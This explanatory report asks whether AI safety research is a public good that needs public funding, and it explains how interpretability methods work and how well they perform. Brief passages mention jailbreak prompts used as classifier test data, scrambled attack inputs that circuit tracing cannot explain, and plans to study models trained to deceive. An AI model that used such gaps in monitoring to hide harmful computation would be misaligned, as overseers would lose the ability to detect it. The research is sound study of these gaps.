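# Whether AI safety research is a public good and how it should be funded

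## What does it mean to call AI safety research a public good?

AI safety research is work meant to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing harm, whether through accidents, through misuse or because a system acts in ways its makers did not intend. Companies that train AI models, universities, non-profit institutes and government bodies all do this research. Since 2024, several groups of scientists and policy researchers have described AI safety as a public good. In economics, a public good is something that many people can use at once without using it up, and that it is impractical to keep non-payers from using. Economists expect markets to supply too little of such goods, so those who call AI safety a public good are usually arguing for public funding.

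How well the label "public good" fits depends on what "AI safety" refers to. The label is hard to apply to interpretability research, which explains a model's behaviour by the computation inside it. The results are mostly ideas, which cost almost nothing to copy, but producing them takes scarce researchers and expensive machines.

### Rivalry and excludability

A good is rival if one person's use of it leaves less for others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Goods* gives rice as an example of a rival good and a Bruckner symphony as an example of a non-rival one. A good is excludable if its owner can, in practice, keep out people who do not pay. A landowner can fence a field, but someone who pays for a street light cannot stop the neighbours from seeing by it. A public good is both non-rival and non-excludable, and the standard example is national defence.

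Paul Samuelson supplied the non-rivalry half in 1954, when he defined a "collective consumption good" as one that each person can consume with "no subtractions" from anyone else's consumption. Textbooks tend to credit him with the whole definition. Desmarais-Tremblay, in *Musgrave, Samuelson, and the crystallization of the standard rationale for public goods*, traces the two-part version to Richard Musgrave in 1969, and the familiar two-by-two table to a 1973 book by Musgrave and Musgrave. With AI examples in its cells, the table looks like this:

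| | Rival | Non-rival |
|---|---|---|
| **Excludable** | Private good: an hour of computing time on an AI chip | Club good: a safety method that a few companies share under a confidentiality agreement |
| **Non-excludable** | Common-pool resource: the open web as a source of training text | Public good: a published method for studying what happens inside a model |

Club goods will matter most later in this report. A club good is non-rival, so its owners could share it more widely and still use it as much as before, but they can exclude non-members and often have a reason to.

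The web is an awkward example of a common-pool resource because copying a page, unlike catching a fish, leaves it there for others. But AI developers may still reduce the web's quality. Chan, Bradley and Rajkumar (2023) argued in *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* that cheap machine-written text could make good material harder to find. They also expected people who get their answers from a chatbot to visit and contribute to the source sites less, which would reduce the sites' advertising income.

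Goods can move from one category to another. Radio broadcasts were open to anyone with a receiver until digital technology let broadcasters exclude people who didn't pay. Law matters as much as technology. Cars are private goods partly because locks are cheap and partly because the state prosecutes theft. For research results, the change usually comes with publication. An interpretability method that one company keeps in-house is in effect a club good with a single member, and it becomes close to a public good when the company publishes it. The economist James Buchanan, in *Pure and Impure Public Goods*, called the orthodox definition of a public good "highly restrictive", and few things meet it perfectly. It is therefore more useful to ask how closely a given AI safety result meets the definition, and for how long.

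### Spillovers and free-riding

Economists call an effect on people outside a transaction an externality. When research benefits outsiders who did not pay for it, the benefit is called a spillover. Public goods always create benefits of this kind, but not everything that creates them is a public good. A beekeeper's bees pollinate the orchard next door whether or not its owner buys honey, but that alone does not make pollination non-rival or impossible to withhold. So evidence that safety research spills over to other companies does not by itself show that it is a public good. Spillovers can still support a case for subsidy. The Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco's *Reasons for Public Support of Research and Development* (1998) bases that case on ordinary industrial research, some of whose improvements reach rival firms that did not pay for them.

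Free-riding means paying less than your share because you benefit from what others spend anyway. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example with two people and a radio station, and the same numbers can be applied to two AI developers, A and B. Suppose a piece of safety research costs 150 and is worth 100 to each developer. It is worth 200 to them together, so the research is worth doing.

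- If they split the cost, each gains 100 − 75 = 25.
- If A pays alone, A loses 50 and B gains 100.
- If neither pays, both get 0.

A does better by not paying, whether B pays (100 instead of 25) or doesn't (0 instead of −50). B faces the same payoffs, so neither pays and both get 0. If both had paid, each would have had 25. Game theorists call this a Prisoner's Dilemma.

The result depends on the numbers. If the research were worth 200 to A, A would gain 50 by funding it alone and would do so even if B refused. It also depends on each party pursuing only its own gain. Desmarais-Tremblay recounts that Musgrave, who set out the free-rider argument in a footnote in 1939, thought a purely selfish motive as unrealistic as a purely altruistic one.

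### Why economists put knowledge in this class

Samuelson's property fits ideas better than it fits most physical things. The idea of a steam engine, once public, is neither rival nor excludable, unlike any particular steam engine. It is harder to explain how this affects the incentive to come up with ideas, and Kenneth Arrow gave the classic treatment of that question.

Arrow (1962), in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, observed that research produces information, which costs very little to pass on. If passing it on costs nothing, the efficient price is also zero, because any higher price turns away users whom it would cost nothing to serve. But a price of zero gives nobody a reason to pay for the research. An inventor who manages to charge for the result has that reason, but the higher price is inefficient because some people who could use the result go without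 it.

Arrow then gave several reasons why inventors have trouble charging for information. A single buyer can reproduce it at little or no cost and so destroy the seller's monopoly. Patents help only partly, because it is hard to define one item of information precisely enough to distinguish it from similar ones. Using the information in a product reveals some of it, and employees who change firms take it with them. Buyers also cannot judge what information is worth until they have it, and by then they have acquired it without paying.

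One of his examples is a metal that elaborate tests show to be heat-resistant. A patent holder might in principle be able to charge everyone who relies on that property, but could hardly charge a second inventor who hears of the result and tests chemically related metals, even though that inventor is also using the discovery. Interpretability research plausibly benefits other developers in the same way, since they can all learn where to start looking from a paper showing that some internal structure exists in one model.

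Arrow added that research is risky and that firms cannot fully insure against its failure without weakening their incentive to succeed. He concluded that a market economy would very likely devote too few resources to invention. His argument is theoretical and doesn't establish the size of the shortfall, which depends on how much of the benefit from a given kind of research goes to people who didn't pay for it.

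Richard Nelson had taken a similar view of basic science in a 1959 paper that Arrow cites. In *Reflections on "The Simple Economics of Basic Research"*, he wrote that most of his argument had held up. He argued that basic research is economically valuable because of the later inventions it makes possible, and that the range of these inventions is unpredictable but often large, so the results belong in the public domain. His one major concession was that some results can be patented, and that firms and universities have patented them. So although knowledge is non-rival by nature, whether it is excludable depends on law, secrecy and custom.

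### How the idea entered AI policy

A prominent statement of the idea came from a three-day meeting in Venice in September 2024. The organisers' announcement, *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024), describes the meeting, which was the third of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series for scientists from China and the West. Participants included the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao and the governance scholars Xue Lan and Gillian Hadfield.

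IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) argues that AI safety must be recognised as a global public good because loss of control over advanced AI, or malicious use of it, could be catastrophic for all of humanity. It asks states to prepare jointly for emergencies and to require developers to make a strong safety case before deploying the most capable models. It also proposes funding independent research through a series of Global AI Safety and Verification Funds, which should grow to "a significant fraction" of worldwide spending on AI research and development.

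The text never mentions rivalry or excludability. It shows that everyone has a stake in the outcome, but not that it would be hard to keep others from using the research or that a company could not profit from doing it. The economic case for funding depends on those two points.

In March 2025, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and partner organisations published a more careful analysis, *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel et al., 2025). It compared the Venice statement with three other documents from 2024 and found that each identified the public good differently. A Chinese report released in Shanghai in July 2024 treated the capacity to govern AI as the public good. The Manhattan Declaration, which 21 researchers and policy professionals signed that September, treated scientific understanding as the public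 good. A United Nations advisory body named several public goods, from knowledge to infrastructure.

Blomquist and colleagues proposed sorting these into levels. The technical level includes the basic safety and reliability of AI systems, along with open-source evaluation tools and testing frameworks. The tools and frameworks can be shared widely without loss, but unlike clean air, they need someone to build and maintain them. The knowledge level consists of scientific understanding, which Blomquist and colleagues said may be a public good itself or only a means of producing the public good that matters. The institutional level covers governance frameworks and practices such as incident response protocols. Countries can readily copy these from one another, but the expertise needed to run them is harder to transfer.

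### Outcome, knowledge and inputs

A simpler division that cuts across those layers is more useful for funding questions. "AI safety" can mean an outcome, the knowledge that helps bring it about, or the inputs used to produce that knowledge.

The outcome that safety research aims for, a low risk of serious harm from AI, is as close to a pure public good as anything in the field. Nobody can exclude a person from living in a world without AI disasters, and one person's safety does not use up another's. The ordinary reliability of a particular product is different because it mainly benefits that product's customers, and the seller can charge them for it.

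The knowledge is non-rival throughout, but its excludability varies. Blomquist and colleagues write that advances in interpretability and robustness typically generate knowledge that intellectual property may restrict for a while but that "ultimately influences practices across the AI safety field", where open preprints and open-source code have been the norm. They offer no data or citation for this. The claim is a plausible description of how the field has worked, but it depends on companies continuing to publish, which they are free to stop doing.

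The inputs to AI safety research are researchers, computing power and money, which are all rival and excludable, as the same paper notes. An engineer who spends a year on interpretability can't spend that year on other work. Access to models is a mixed case, because a trained model's file can be copied without loss, but running the model takes computing power, and a company that lets outsiders study it gives up staff time and some secrecy. So even when the knowledge is a pure public good, someone has to pay for the private goods needed to produce it.

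The distinction also affects what money can achieve. Blomquist and colleagues use a classification from the study of global public goods. Some goods depend on the sum of everyone's efforts. Others, called weakest-link goods, depend on the weakest participant, as disease control does, because an outbreak anywhere can cross borders. With a "single best-shot" good, one success is enough for everybody, and they suggest that a fundamental advance in robustness might be one. Interpretability knowledge also looks like a best-shot good, but the outcome looks much more like a weakest-link good, since a single careless developer could cause harm that reaches everyone. Funding excellent research therefore secures the outcome only if the least careful developers use the results.

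Blomquist and colleagues name three difficulties with the public-good framing as a whole:

- **Accountability.** Calling safety everyone's responsibility may weaken the pressure on the few companies and states that could do most about it.
- **Entanglement.** Some safety research also makes AI systems more capable, and the authors count better interpretability among the possible examples, so governments may hesitate to share it.
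- **Equity.** Safety requirements written by rich countries could slow the use of AI in poorer ones that had little say in them.

They also worry that calling safety research a public good could discourage the private spending it was meant to supplement, if the world comes to expect companies to give away their safety advances while still paying for them.

### The vocabulary of model internals

Discussions of interpretability often refer to a model's weights and its internal activity. A modern AI model consists largely of its weights, a very long list of numbers that training adjusts until the model does its task well. When the model runs, it combines the weights with the input to produce further numbers at each stage of the calculation. These further numbers are its internal activity, and they change with each input while the weights stay the same. Anyone who holds the weights can record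 all of the internal activity, but the numbers aren't labeled with what they represent.

Interpretability research tries to explain what a model does by what it computes internally. Without such methods, a researcher can only give the model inputs and observe its outputs.

A feature is a direction or pattern in a model's internal activity that corresponds to a recognisable concept, such as a city, a language or an error in computer code. If we treat the numbers at some stage of the model's calculation as the coordinates of a point, that point lies further along the feature's direction when the concept is present. Individual numbers seldom match individual concepts, so researchers need special methods to extract features.

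A circuit is a set of connected features or components that together carry out an identifiable computation. One circuit might detect that a name has already appeared in a sentence and copy it to where it belongs.

A probe is a simple classifier that reads a property off a model's internal activity. To build one, a researcher records the activity while the model processes, say, true and false statements, and fits a rule that separates the two groups. The rule can then flag new cases. A successful probe shows that the information is present in the model, but not that the model uses it.

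### Other kinds of safety research

Interpretability is one of several branches of safety research. Testing, also called evaluation, measures what a model can do and how it behaves, often by trying to provoke dangerous behaviour before release. Work on training methods aims to produce models that follow instructions and decline harmful requests. Robustness research tries to keep a model's behaviour stable when inputs are unusual or hostile. These branches differ as economic goods. A test can lose its value once its questions leak into training data, so unlike a theorem, it is not perfectly non-rival. Better training methods often improve the product, which gives a developer a commercial reason to pay for them and sometimes to keep them secret.

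## How are features and circuits found, and how good are the results?

Interpretability research can benefit other developers only if its results are correct and provide information that a simpler method would not. Much of the field's effort since 2023 has gone into extracting features with sparse autoencoders and connecting those features into circuits. The results describe real structure inside models, but they leave much of the computation unexplained, and simpler methods have beaten sparse autoencoders in several practical tests.

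### Why single neurons are hard to read

In many layers of a language model, each number in the internal activity is the output of a simple unit called a neuron. Neurons that stand for a single concept seem to be rare in large language models, according to *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022). *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical account of deep learning, gives the example of a neuron that responds to city names, date formats, programming-language tokens and proper names, depending on the context. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic.

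The leading explanation is superposition. A model has more features than neurons, so it can't give each feature its own neuron. Instead, each feature gets a direction in the space of all the neurons' outputs, and the directions overlap. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) illustrates the problem with three colours in two dimensions. Suppose the directions for red, green and blue point 120 degrees apart. To read how strongly a colour is present, we measure how far the neurons' combined output lies along that colour's direction.

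- If only red is present, at strength 1, the readings are 1 for red and −0.5 each for green and blue. Networks commonly set negative values to zero, which removes the two false readings.
- If red and green are both present at strength 1, each reads 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. The colours are right, but the strengths are half what they should be.

This kind of error, called interference, does little harm as long as the colours seldom occur together. *Toy Models of Superposition* tested this idea by training small networks to store five features in two dimensions. The networks stored only the two most important features when the features occurred often, but all five when each was rare.

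*Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) explains that real models have thousands of dimensions, which leaves room for a great many directions that are almost perpendicular. Two random directions in d dimensions typically overlap by about 1/√d, on a scale where 0 means perpendicular and 1 means identical. With 4,000 dimensions, the overlap is about 0.016, compared with 0.5 for the colours. A model can therefore hold far more features than it has neurons with little interference, but anyone who examines a single neuron sees a mixture of features. Researchers have to recover the directions without knowing in advance what they represent.

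### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder is a small separate network that does this. Researchers run the model on a large amount of text, record its internal activity at one place, and train the autoencoder on the recordings. The model itself doesn't change. For each recording x, the autoencoder does two things:

- The **encoder** turns x into a list of feature strengths f₁, f₂, … fₙ, with many more entries than x has. It sets negative values to zero.
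- The **decoder** multiplies each feature's strength by that feature's direction and adds up the results. The sum is the reconstruction, x̂.

Training adjusts the encoder and decoder to make the following loss as small as possible:

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₙ)

The first term is the squared distance between the recording and its reconstruction. The second is the sparsity penalty, which grows with the total strength of the active features. The researcher chooses λ, which sets the weight of sparsity relative to accuracy.

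The colour example shows why the penalty is necessary. Let red point along (1, 0), green along (−0.5, 0.87) and blue along (−0.5, −0.87), and suppose the recording is x = (2, 0), with λ = 0.1. Here are four ways to describe it:

| Red | Green | Blue | Reconstruction | Squared error | Penalty | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | (0, 0) | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | (2, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
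| 2 | 0 | 0 | (2, 0) | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 1.95 | 0 | 0 | (1.95, 0) | 0.0025 | 0.195 | 0.1975 |

"Red at 2" and "red at 3 with some green and blue" both reproduce the recording perfectly, so accuracy alone can't separate them. The penalty favours the description with one active colour, but it also means that slightly understating red gives the lowest loss. *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, by Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, proposed a design that reduces this distortion. Other designs limit the number of active features directly.

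The features have no names at first. To label one, a researcher collects the passages of text on which it is most active, and a person or another language model writes a description that fits them. To check the description, researchers commonly give it to a language model, have the model predict how active the feature will be on new passages, and correlate the predictions with the feature's actual activity.

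These labels can be wrong even when they look convincing. In a study of arithmetic, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic read the text examples for one feature and took it to mean "the sum ends in 5". When they ran the model on all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100, they found that the feature responded to a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9. Researchers can't run every possible input for a feature that seems to concern deception or refusal, so similar mistakes are much harder to catch.

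The method scaled up quickly. In 2023, researchers at Anthropic extracted about 4,000 features from the 512 neurons of a one-layer model. In 2024, they extracted up to 34 million from Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of the company's commercial models. Researchers choose the number of features before training starts, and a larger dictionary often splits one concept into several narrower ones, so these numbers don't measure how many concepts a model has. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with the word "during" and found no feature that was active on all twelve. The features also became narrower as the dictionary grew.

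### From features to circuits

A list of active features shows which concepts are present at one point in the model, but not the steps the model takes from input to answer. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) sets out a method for following those steps.

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its attention layers move information between token positions, and its MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layers process the information at each position using many neurons. The method replaces the neurons in the MLP layers with more readable features.

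Ameisen and colleagues built a replacement model whose features come from a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder. An autoencoder reproduces the activity it receives, whereas a transcoder predicts an MLP layer's output from its input, so it can stand in for the layer's computation. "Cross-layer" means that a feature reads from one layer and can contribute to the output of every later one. They trained transcoders with up to 10 million features for an 18-layer research model and up to 30 million for Claude 3.5 Haiku.

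The replacement model makes errors that accumulate from layer to layer. To correct them for the prompt under study, the researchers add back the difference between each real MLP output and its reconstruction, and they copy the attention patterns from the original model. These corrections force the replacement model's output to match the original's exactly, but it may still arrive at that output in a different way.

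Researchers draw an attribution graph whose nodes are the active features, the tokens of the prompt, the possible outputs and the error corrections. Each edge shows how much one node directly contributes to another, calculated as the source's strength times the weight of the connection. For example, a feature with strength 3 that connects to another with weight 0.5 contributes 1.5. A feature's incoming edges add up to its total input.

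Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of edges, so the researchers remove the nodes and edges that influence the output least. This typically cuts the number of nodes by a factor of ten and reduces the share of behaviour explained by about 20%. They then manually group features with similar roles.

**Intervene.** The graph is still a hypothesis about the original model. To test it, the researchers suppress or strengthen a group of features in that model and check whether the other features and the output change as the graph predicts.

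### The Dallas example

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. One prompt was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin". It might first work out that Dallas is in Texas and then find the capital of Texas, or it might have learned a direct association between Dallas and Austin from its training text.

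The attribution graph contained both a two-step route from Dallas to Austin and a more direct shortcut. In the two-step route, features for Dallas activated features for Texas. Features for the word "capital" activated a group of features that promotes naming a capital city, and this group combined with the Texas features to promote "Austin".

The researchers then suppressed one group at a time in the original model. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but left the "name a capital" features largely unaffected. The model then answered with other state capitals. When they suppressed the "name a capital" features, the model gave answers that weren't capitals.

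The researchers got more direct evidence for the intermediate step by swapping features. They ran the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas and noted which features represented California. They then returned to the Dallas prompt, suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones, and the model answered "Sacramento", the capital of California. If the model had used only the shortcut from Dallas to Austin, swapping the state features should not have produced that answer.

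The evidence has some limits. Lindsey and colleagues pushed features to a negative multiple of their normal strength, which is a stronger intervention than switching them off. Some of the agreement between features also follows automatically from the way the intervention works, so they put most weight on changes in the model's answers. However, they fixed their labels and groups before measuring the effects, so they couldn't adjust the groups to fit the results. *ADAG* (2026) also reports the two-step circuit in Llama 3.1 8B, an openly available model.

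Some predictions are less accurate. For 36 + 59, Ameisen and colleagues found one path in Claude 3.5 Haiku that computes the last digit and others that estimate the sum. When they suppressed the features for the 6 in 36, the model answered 98 instead of 95, as if it had added 9 and 9 in the last column. By the same logic, suppressing the features for the 9 in 59 should have given 92, but the model answered 91.

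### How complete and faithful the explanations are

Lindsey and colleagues estimated that attribution graphs gave them "satisfying insight" for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, though another team might have scored the same graphs differently. They also wrote that even the successful cases capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms, and that the published examples are a biased sample because they chose them from the successes.

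More formal tests measure completeness, which is how much of the computation an explanation covers. When the largest replacement for the 18-layer model ran without corrections, its most likely next token matched the original's in 50% of cases. The test excluded easy tokens, which the original model predicted with at least 80% confidence. On Claude 3.5 Haiku, the largest transcoder missed 21.7% of the MLP activity by a normalised error measure, even with an average of 235 active features per token.

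Ameisen and colleagues also scored individual graphs on two measures. The completeness score is the share of input to the important nodes that comes from readable sources rather than error corrections. The replacement score is stricter because it counts only paths from the prompt to the output that avoid error corrections entirely. One example graph had a completeness score of 0.80 and a replacement score of 0.61. With a separate transcoder for each layer, the scores for the same prompt were 0.78 and 0.37. So a graph can explain most of the input to its important nodes even when much of the influence from prompt to output passes through error corrections.

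An explanation is faithful if the original model uses the mechanism that the graph describes. A replacement model could reproduce every output while using a different mechanism. The researchers compared the influence that the graphs assigned to one feature over another with the effect of suppressing the first feature in the original model. The rank correlation was 0.72, which is good for a method that generates hypotheses. They also made the same changes to both models and compared the effects. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 would be a perfect match). The differences grew over further layers, and the predicted size of the effects became very inaccurate.

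One kind of failure that matters for safety work arises because the method copies the model's attention patterns without explaining them. If a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later breaks off after "Aunt", the model continues with "Sally". The graph shows that "Sally" came from earlier in the text but leaves out the interesting part, which is why the model attended to that word. Similarly, for a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph showed that the model copied the letter of the correct option but not how it identified that option as correct. The Anthropic group has since published an extension that also traces attention.

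The other failure involves unusual inputs. When Ameisen and colleagues gave the model a scrambled request for password-stealing software, it refused, but they couldn't trace where the refusal came from. The transcoder had learned from ordinary text and reconstructed this input badly, so nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error corrections. Attacks on models often use strange inputs like this, so the method may work worst on the inputs a safety team would most want explained.

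The work is also slow. A pruned graph can still contain hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges, and someone has to read and group them. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced free software for making the graphs on models whose weights anyone can download. Others have since tried to automate the reading. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) used a public dictionary of about 2.5 million features for Google's Gemma 2 2B, and had a language model write variations of each prompt to show what the features respond to. *ADAG* groups and describes the features automatically, and was tested on questions like the Dallas one.

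### Tests against simpler methods

Nobody has a list of the concepts that a real model uses, so the features a sparse autoencoder finds cannot be checked against one. Several groups therefore asked whether the features help with some practical task, and whether they help more than an ordinary method would.

In a March 2025 paper, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind compared an autoencoder with simple probes for detecting harmful intent in what users ask a chatbot. They trained on 4,046 prompts and tested on 3,850 from different sources, with types of jailbreak (wording meant to get past a model's refusals) that were absent from the training data. The test also included harmless requests that looked harmful, such as an instruction to repeat an alarming sentence in capital letters. They expected the autoencoder to do well because a classifier that relies on a few meaningful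 features should have less opportunity to fit coincidental patterns in the training data.

The measure of success was the probability that a classifier scores a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A linear probe, which takes a weighted sum of the model's raw activity, scored 1.0 on the training data and 0.999 on the new data. No classifier based on a single autoencoder feature could fit even the training data. A classifier using about 20 features fitted the training data and handled similar prompts well, but it did distinctly worse than the probe on the new data. Training the autoencoder further on chat conversations closed only about half the gap.

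The researchers also trained a linear probe on the autoencoder's reconstructions instead of the original activity. On the new data, it scored about 0.05 lower than a probe on the original activity, which suggests that the autoencoder had lost some relevant information. The features did help expose a flaw in the data. One of the best at separating harmful from harmless prompts was responding to question marks, which worked because only the harmless set contained questions. The researchers corrected the data before running the comparison, which also helped the linear probe.

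In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested the same idea much more broadly, on 113 yes-or-no tasks such as telling whether a headline ran on the front page. They imagined a practitioner who picks whichever of five standard methods does best on validation data, and measured whether adding autoencoder probes to the choices improved the practitioner's results on separate test data. With plenty of balanced data, the practitioner picked the autoencoder probe in 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance fell slightly.

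The researchers had expected sparse autoencoders to help more in difficult conditions, so they tested them with as few as two training examples, with one answer much rarer than the other, and with up to half the labels flipped. Autoencoders brought no meaningful improvement on average in any of these conditions. On eight tasks where the test prompts differed from the training prompts, such as by being in another language, ordinary logistic regression (a standard linear classifier) generally did better. In a later post, *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, the researchers wrote that promising results had repeatedly "tricked" them at first, then disappeared once they found a strong alternative to compare with.

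The two studies are less independent than they look, because Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda worked on both, and both relied mainly on Google DeepMind's autoencoders for Gemma 2 9B. However, Kantamneni and colleagues repeated their core results on Llama 3.1 8B with another group's autoencoders.

AxBench, a benchmark that Wu and colleagues released in early 2025, tests steering, which means changing a model's internal activity to change what it writes. Each method must get a Gemma 2 model to include a given concept in its answers while still responding sensibly. Asking for the concept in the prompt worked better than every method that altered internal activity. Among those methods, sparse autoencoders did worse than several simpler ones. Smith and colleagues cited this result as one reason for changing course.

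*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested autoencoders on artificial activity generated from known features, and they found only 9% of those features. The ICML 2026 version of the paper gives 7–9% for three of the four designs it tested, although these designs accounted for about 71% of the variation in the data. An autoencoder can therefore reproduce activity fairly well with the wrong features, which is a serious problem for a field that has often used reconstruction to measure progress. Artificial data may be harder or easier than the activity of a real model, so the 9% figure can't be applied directly to Claude or Gemma.

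### How researchers responded

Google DeepMind's interpretability team had earlier named scaling up sparse autoencoders as one of its two main goals in a progress update. After comparing them with probes, the team stopped prioritizing basic research on them. Smith and colleagues wrote that autoencoders were unlikely to be a "magic bullet" and that the field was probably over-invested in them, though they expected to keep using them for some purposes. They based this on a series of disappointing results, including known flaws in the features, and said their own experiment wouldn't have been enough on its own.

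Sam Marks, who had earlier used autoencoder features to remove a gender bias from a classifier, disagreed about what the probing experiments had shown. He argued that even an autoencoder that broke a model's activity down perfectly might not give better classifiers than a linear probe. The experiments tested whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on a few understandable concepts, and he had seen little reason to expect that they would. Another commenter on the same post pointed out that the people who label the data define concepts such as "harmful intent". The model may use a slightly different concept, and an autoencoder that correctly found the model's version would then score worse than the probe.

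The DeepMind researchers answered that detecting harmful intent is a task people care about, and that they would have accepted a small gap. They agreed that the best uses of autoencoders so far were in discovery and in suggesting hypotheses. A linear probe needs labelled examples of what it is meant to detect, so it can't reveal a problem that nobody has thought of. An autoencoder might, because it needs no labels. The negative results are strong evidence against using autoencoders to detect a known property for which good examples exist, but much weaker evidence against using them to search for unknown ones. Even in that search, simpler methods have sometimes done as well. Kantamneni and colleagues found the same kinds of flaws in datasets with an ordinary probe as with autoencoders, by looking at the texts on which the probe was most active.

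Many researchers have since taken a more pragmatic approach. They start from a task and use whichever method does it best, and they no longer try to list a model's true concepts. Smith and colleagues planned to compare different versions of a model and to study models deliberately trained to deceive. The older tools remain in use. In December 2025 Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope 2, a free collection of sparse autoencoders and transcoders for its Gemma 3 models, the largest of which has 27 billion weights.

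### Reading what a model is disposed to say

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., Anthropic, July 2026) introduced the Jacobian lens, a method that doesn't need a trained dictionary. It translates a model's internal activity into words that the activity makes the model more likely to produce, immediately or later in the text.

Let h be the activity at some layer and h_final the activity at the last layer, from which the model computes its next token. A small change in h causes some change in h_final, and the table of all these effects is a Jacobian matrix. On a single prompt, the matrix mixes the general meaning of the activity with the use that the model makes of it in that prompt. The researchers therefore average over many positions in a thousand prompts:

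J = average of ∂h_final / ∂h

To read a particular h, the researchers multiply it by J and apply the model's output step, which produces a ranked list of tokens. When they asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect deeply, the lists included "halfway" and "done" as the model counted, although neither word appeared in the prompt or the answer. On other prompts, the lists showed that the model had detected a bug in code or an instruction hidden in search results.

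The researchers then tested whether these representations affect what the model does. When they suppressed the representations, the model could still write fluently and handle routine inferences, but it had trouble with more complex reasoning. In another experiment, they trained a model to state ethical principles whenever someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect. Its behaviour also improved in conversations without interruptions. When the researchers removed the representations that this training had added, most of the improvement disappeared. Both results support the claim that the model uses the representations in its reasoning, which a successful probe cannot show on its own.

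The term "global workspace" comes from a theory of human consciousness in which a small amount of information becomes available to many parts of the brain at once. Gurnee and colleagues claim that something in the model functions similarly, but take no position on whether the model has experiences. Anthropic invited outside comments, including *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026) by Dehaene and Naccache, two neuroscientists who helped develop the theory.

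In its basic form, the lens can detect only concepts that correspond to a single token, and its output for roughly the first third of the layers is mostly noise. It also cannot detect most of the model's features, so a harmful computation could in principle go unnoticed.

Setting up the method takes only a thousand prompts and doesn't require a dictionary of millions of features. The website Neuronpedia offers readouts for open models, and Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduced a small example on one. The more ambitious findings about Claude still rest on Anthropic's own experiments, because the public can't download Claude's weights and record its internal activity.

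## Do findings about one model help other developers?

After Anthropic published the Jacobian lens, any developer could use the method for free, but each had to run it on its own models to learn about them. Published interpretability methods are generally useful to any developer, whereas a trained dictionary of features is mainly useful to people who study the same model. A finding about one model can help other developers, depending on whether their models have a similar internal structure.

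### What a second user gets free

| Product | Example | Rival? | What a second user still pays for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published method | The training recipe for a sparse autoencoder | No | Skilled staff to implement it and computing time to apply it to each model |
| Software | Code that draws attribution graphs | No | Computing time and work to adapt the code to other models |
| Trained sparse autoencoder | One of Google's dictionaries for Gemma | No | Very little for work on the same model, but a new training run for any other |
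| Finding about one model | Claude 3.5 Haiku's route from Dallas through Texas to Austin | No | Experiments to check whether it holds in another model |
| Trained researcher | An engineer who has trained dictionaries on large models | Yes | A salary, while the previous employer loses the engineer's time |

Google's sparse autoencoders for its open Gemma models are a good example of how much other researchers can get for free. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan et al., 2024) released more than 400 of them for Gemma 2, with over 30 million learned features in total, under a licence that requires only attribution. Its successor, Gemma Scope 2, also includes tutorials, a notebook for training new autoencoders and the internal tool Google DeepMind's researchers used to record Gemma 3's activity. A university group can therefore start experiments on Gemma without paying for a training run.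 If the group wants to study a Llama model instead, it can reuse the notebook but not the autoencoders.

Even a generous release can leave out something that users need. The Qwen team at the Chinese company Alibaba discards unusually large recordings before it trains its dictionaries, but doesn't state the cut-off. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), which compares dictionaries from several organisations, therefore tries cut-offs of 5, 10 and 20 times the median size. Skilled people can usually work around such gaps, but they are the only rival item in the table. Blomquist and colleagues note that the expertise needed to apply safety knowledge is still concentrated in a few institutions and regions, so a free paper is less useful to a group with nobody to implement it.

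### How results reach other developers

Most of the knowledge spreads through papers and open software, which competitors can read the day they appear. Open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download) also spread knowledge, because outsiders can record their internal activity and check one another's results. Open weights also influence which models get studied. *AI Dominance Requires Interpretability and Standards for Transparency and Security* (Bau, McGrath and colleagues, 2025) reported that research on the internals of reasoning models had concentrated on the Chinese model DeepSeek R1, even though OpenAI had released reasoning models earlier, because OpenAI gave outsiders no access to its models' computations. A developer that opens its weights can thus receive research on its own model that it did not pay for. Google DeepMind (2024) seems to have wanted this, since it said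 when it released Gemma Scope that it hoped to make Gemma 2 the best model family for open interpretability research.

Bau and colleagues had a stake in this question, since they were asking the US government to fund the field and Bau directs one of the projects they recommended. That project, the National Deep Inference Fabric, is a compromise between open and closed models. Researchers send their code to a secure system that holds the model. The code can read and change the model's internal activity, while the developer keeps the weights.

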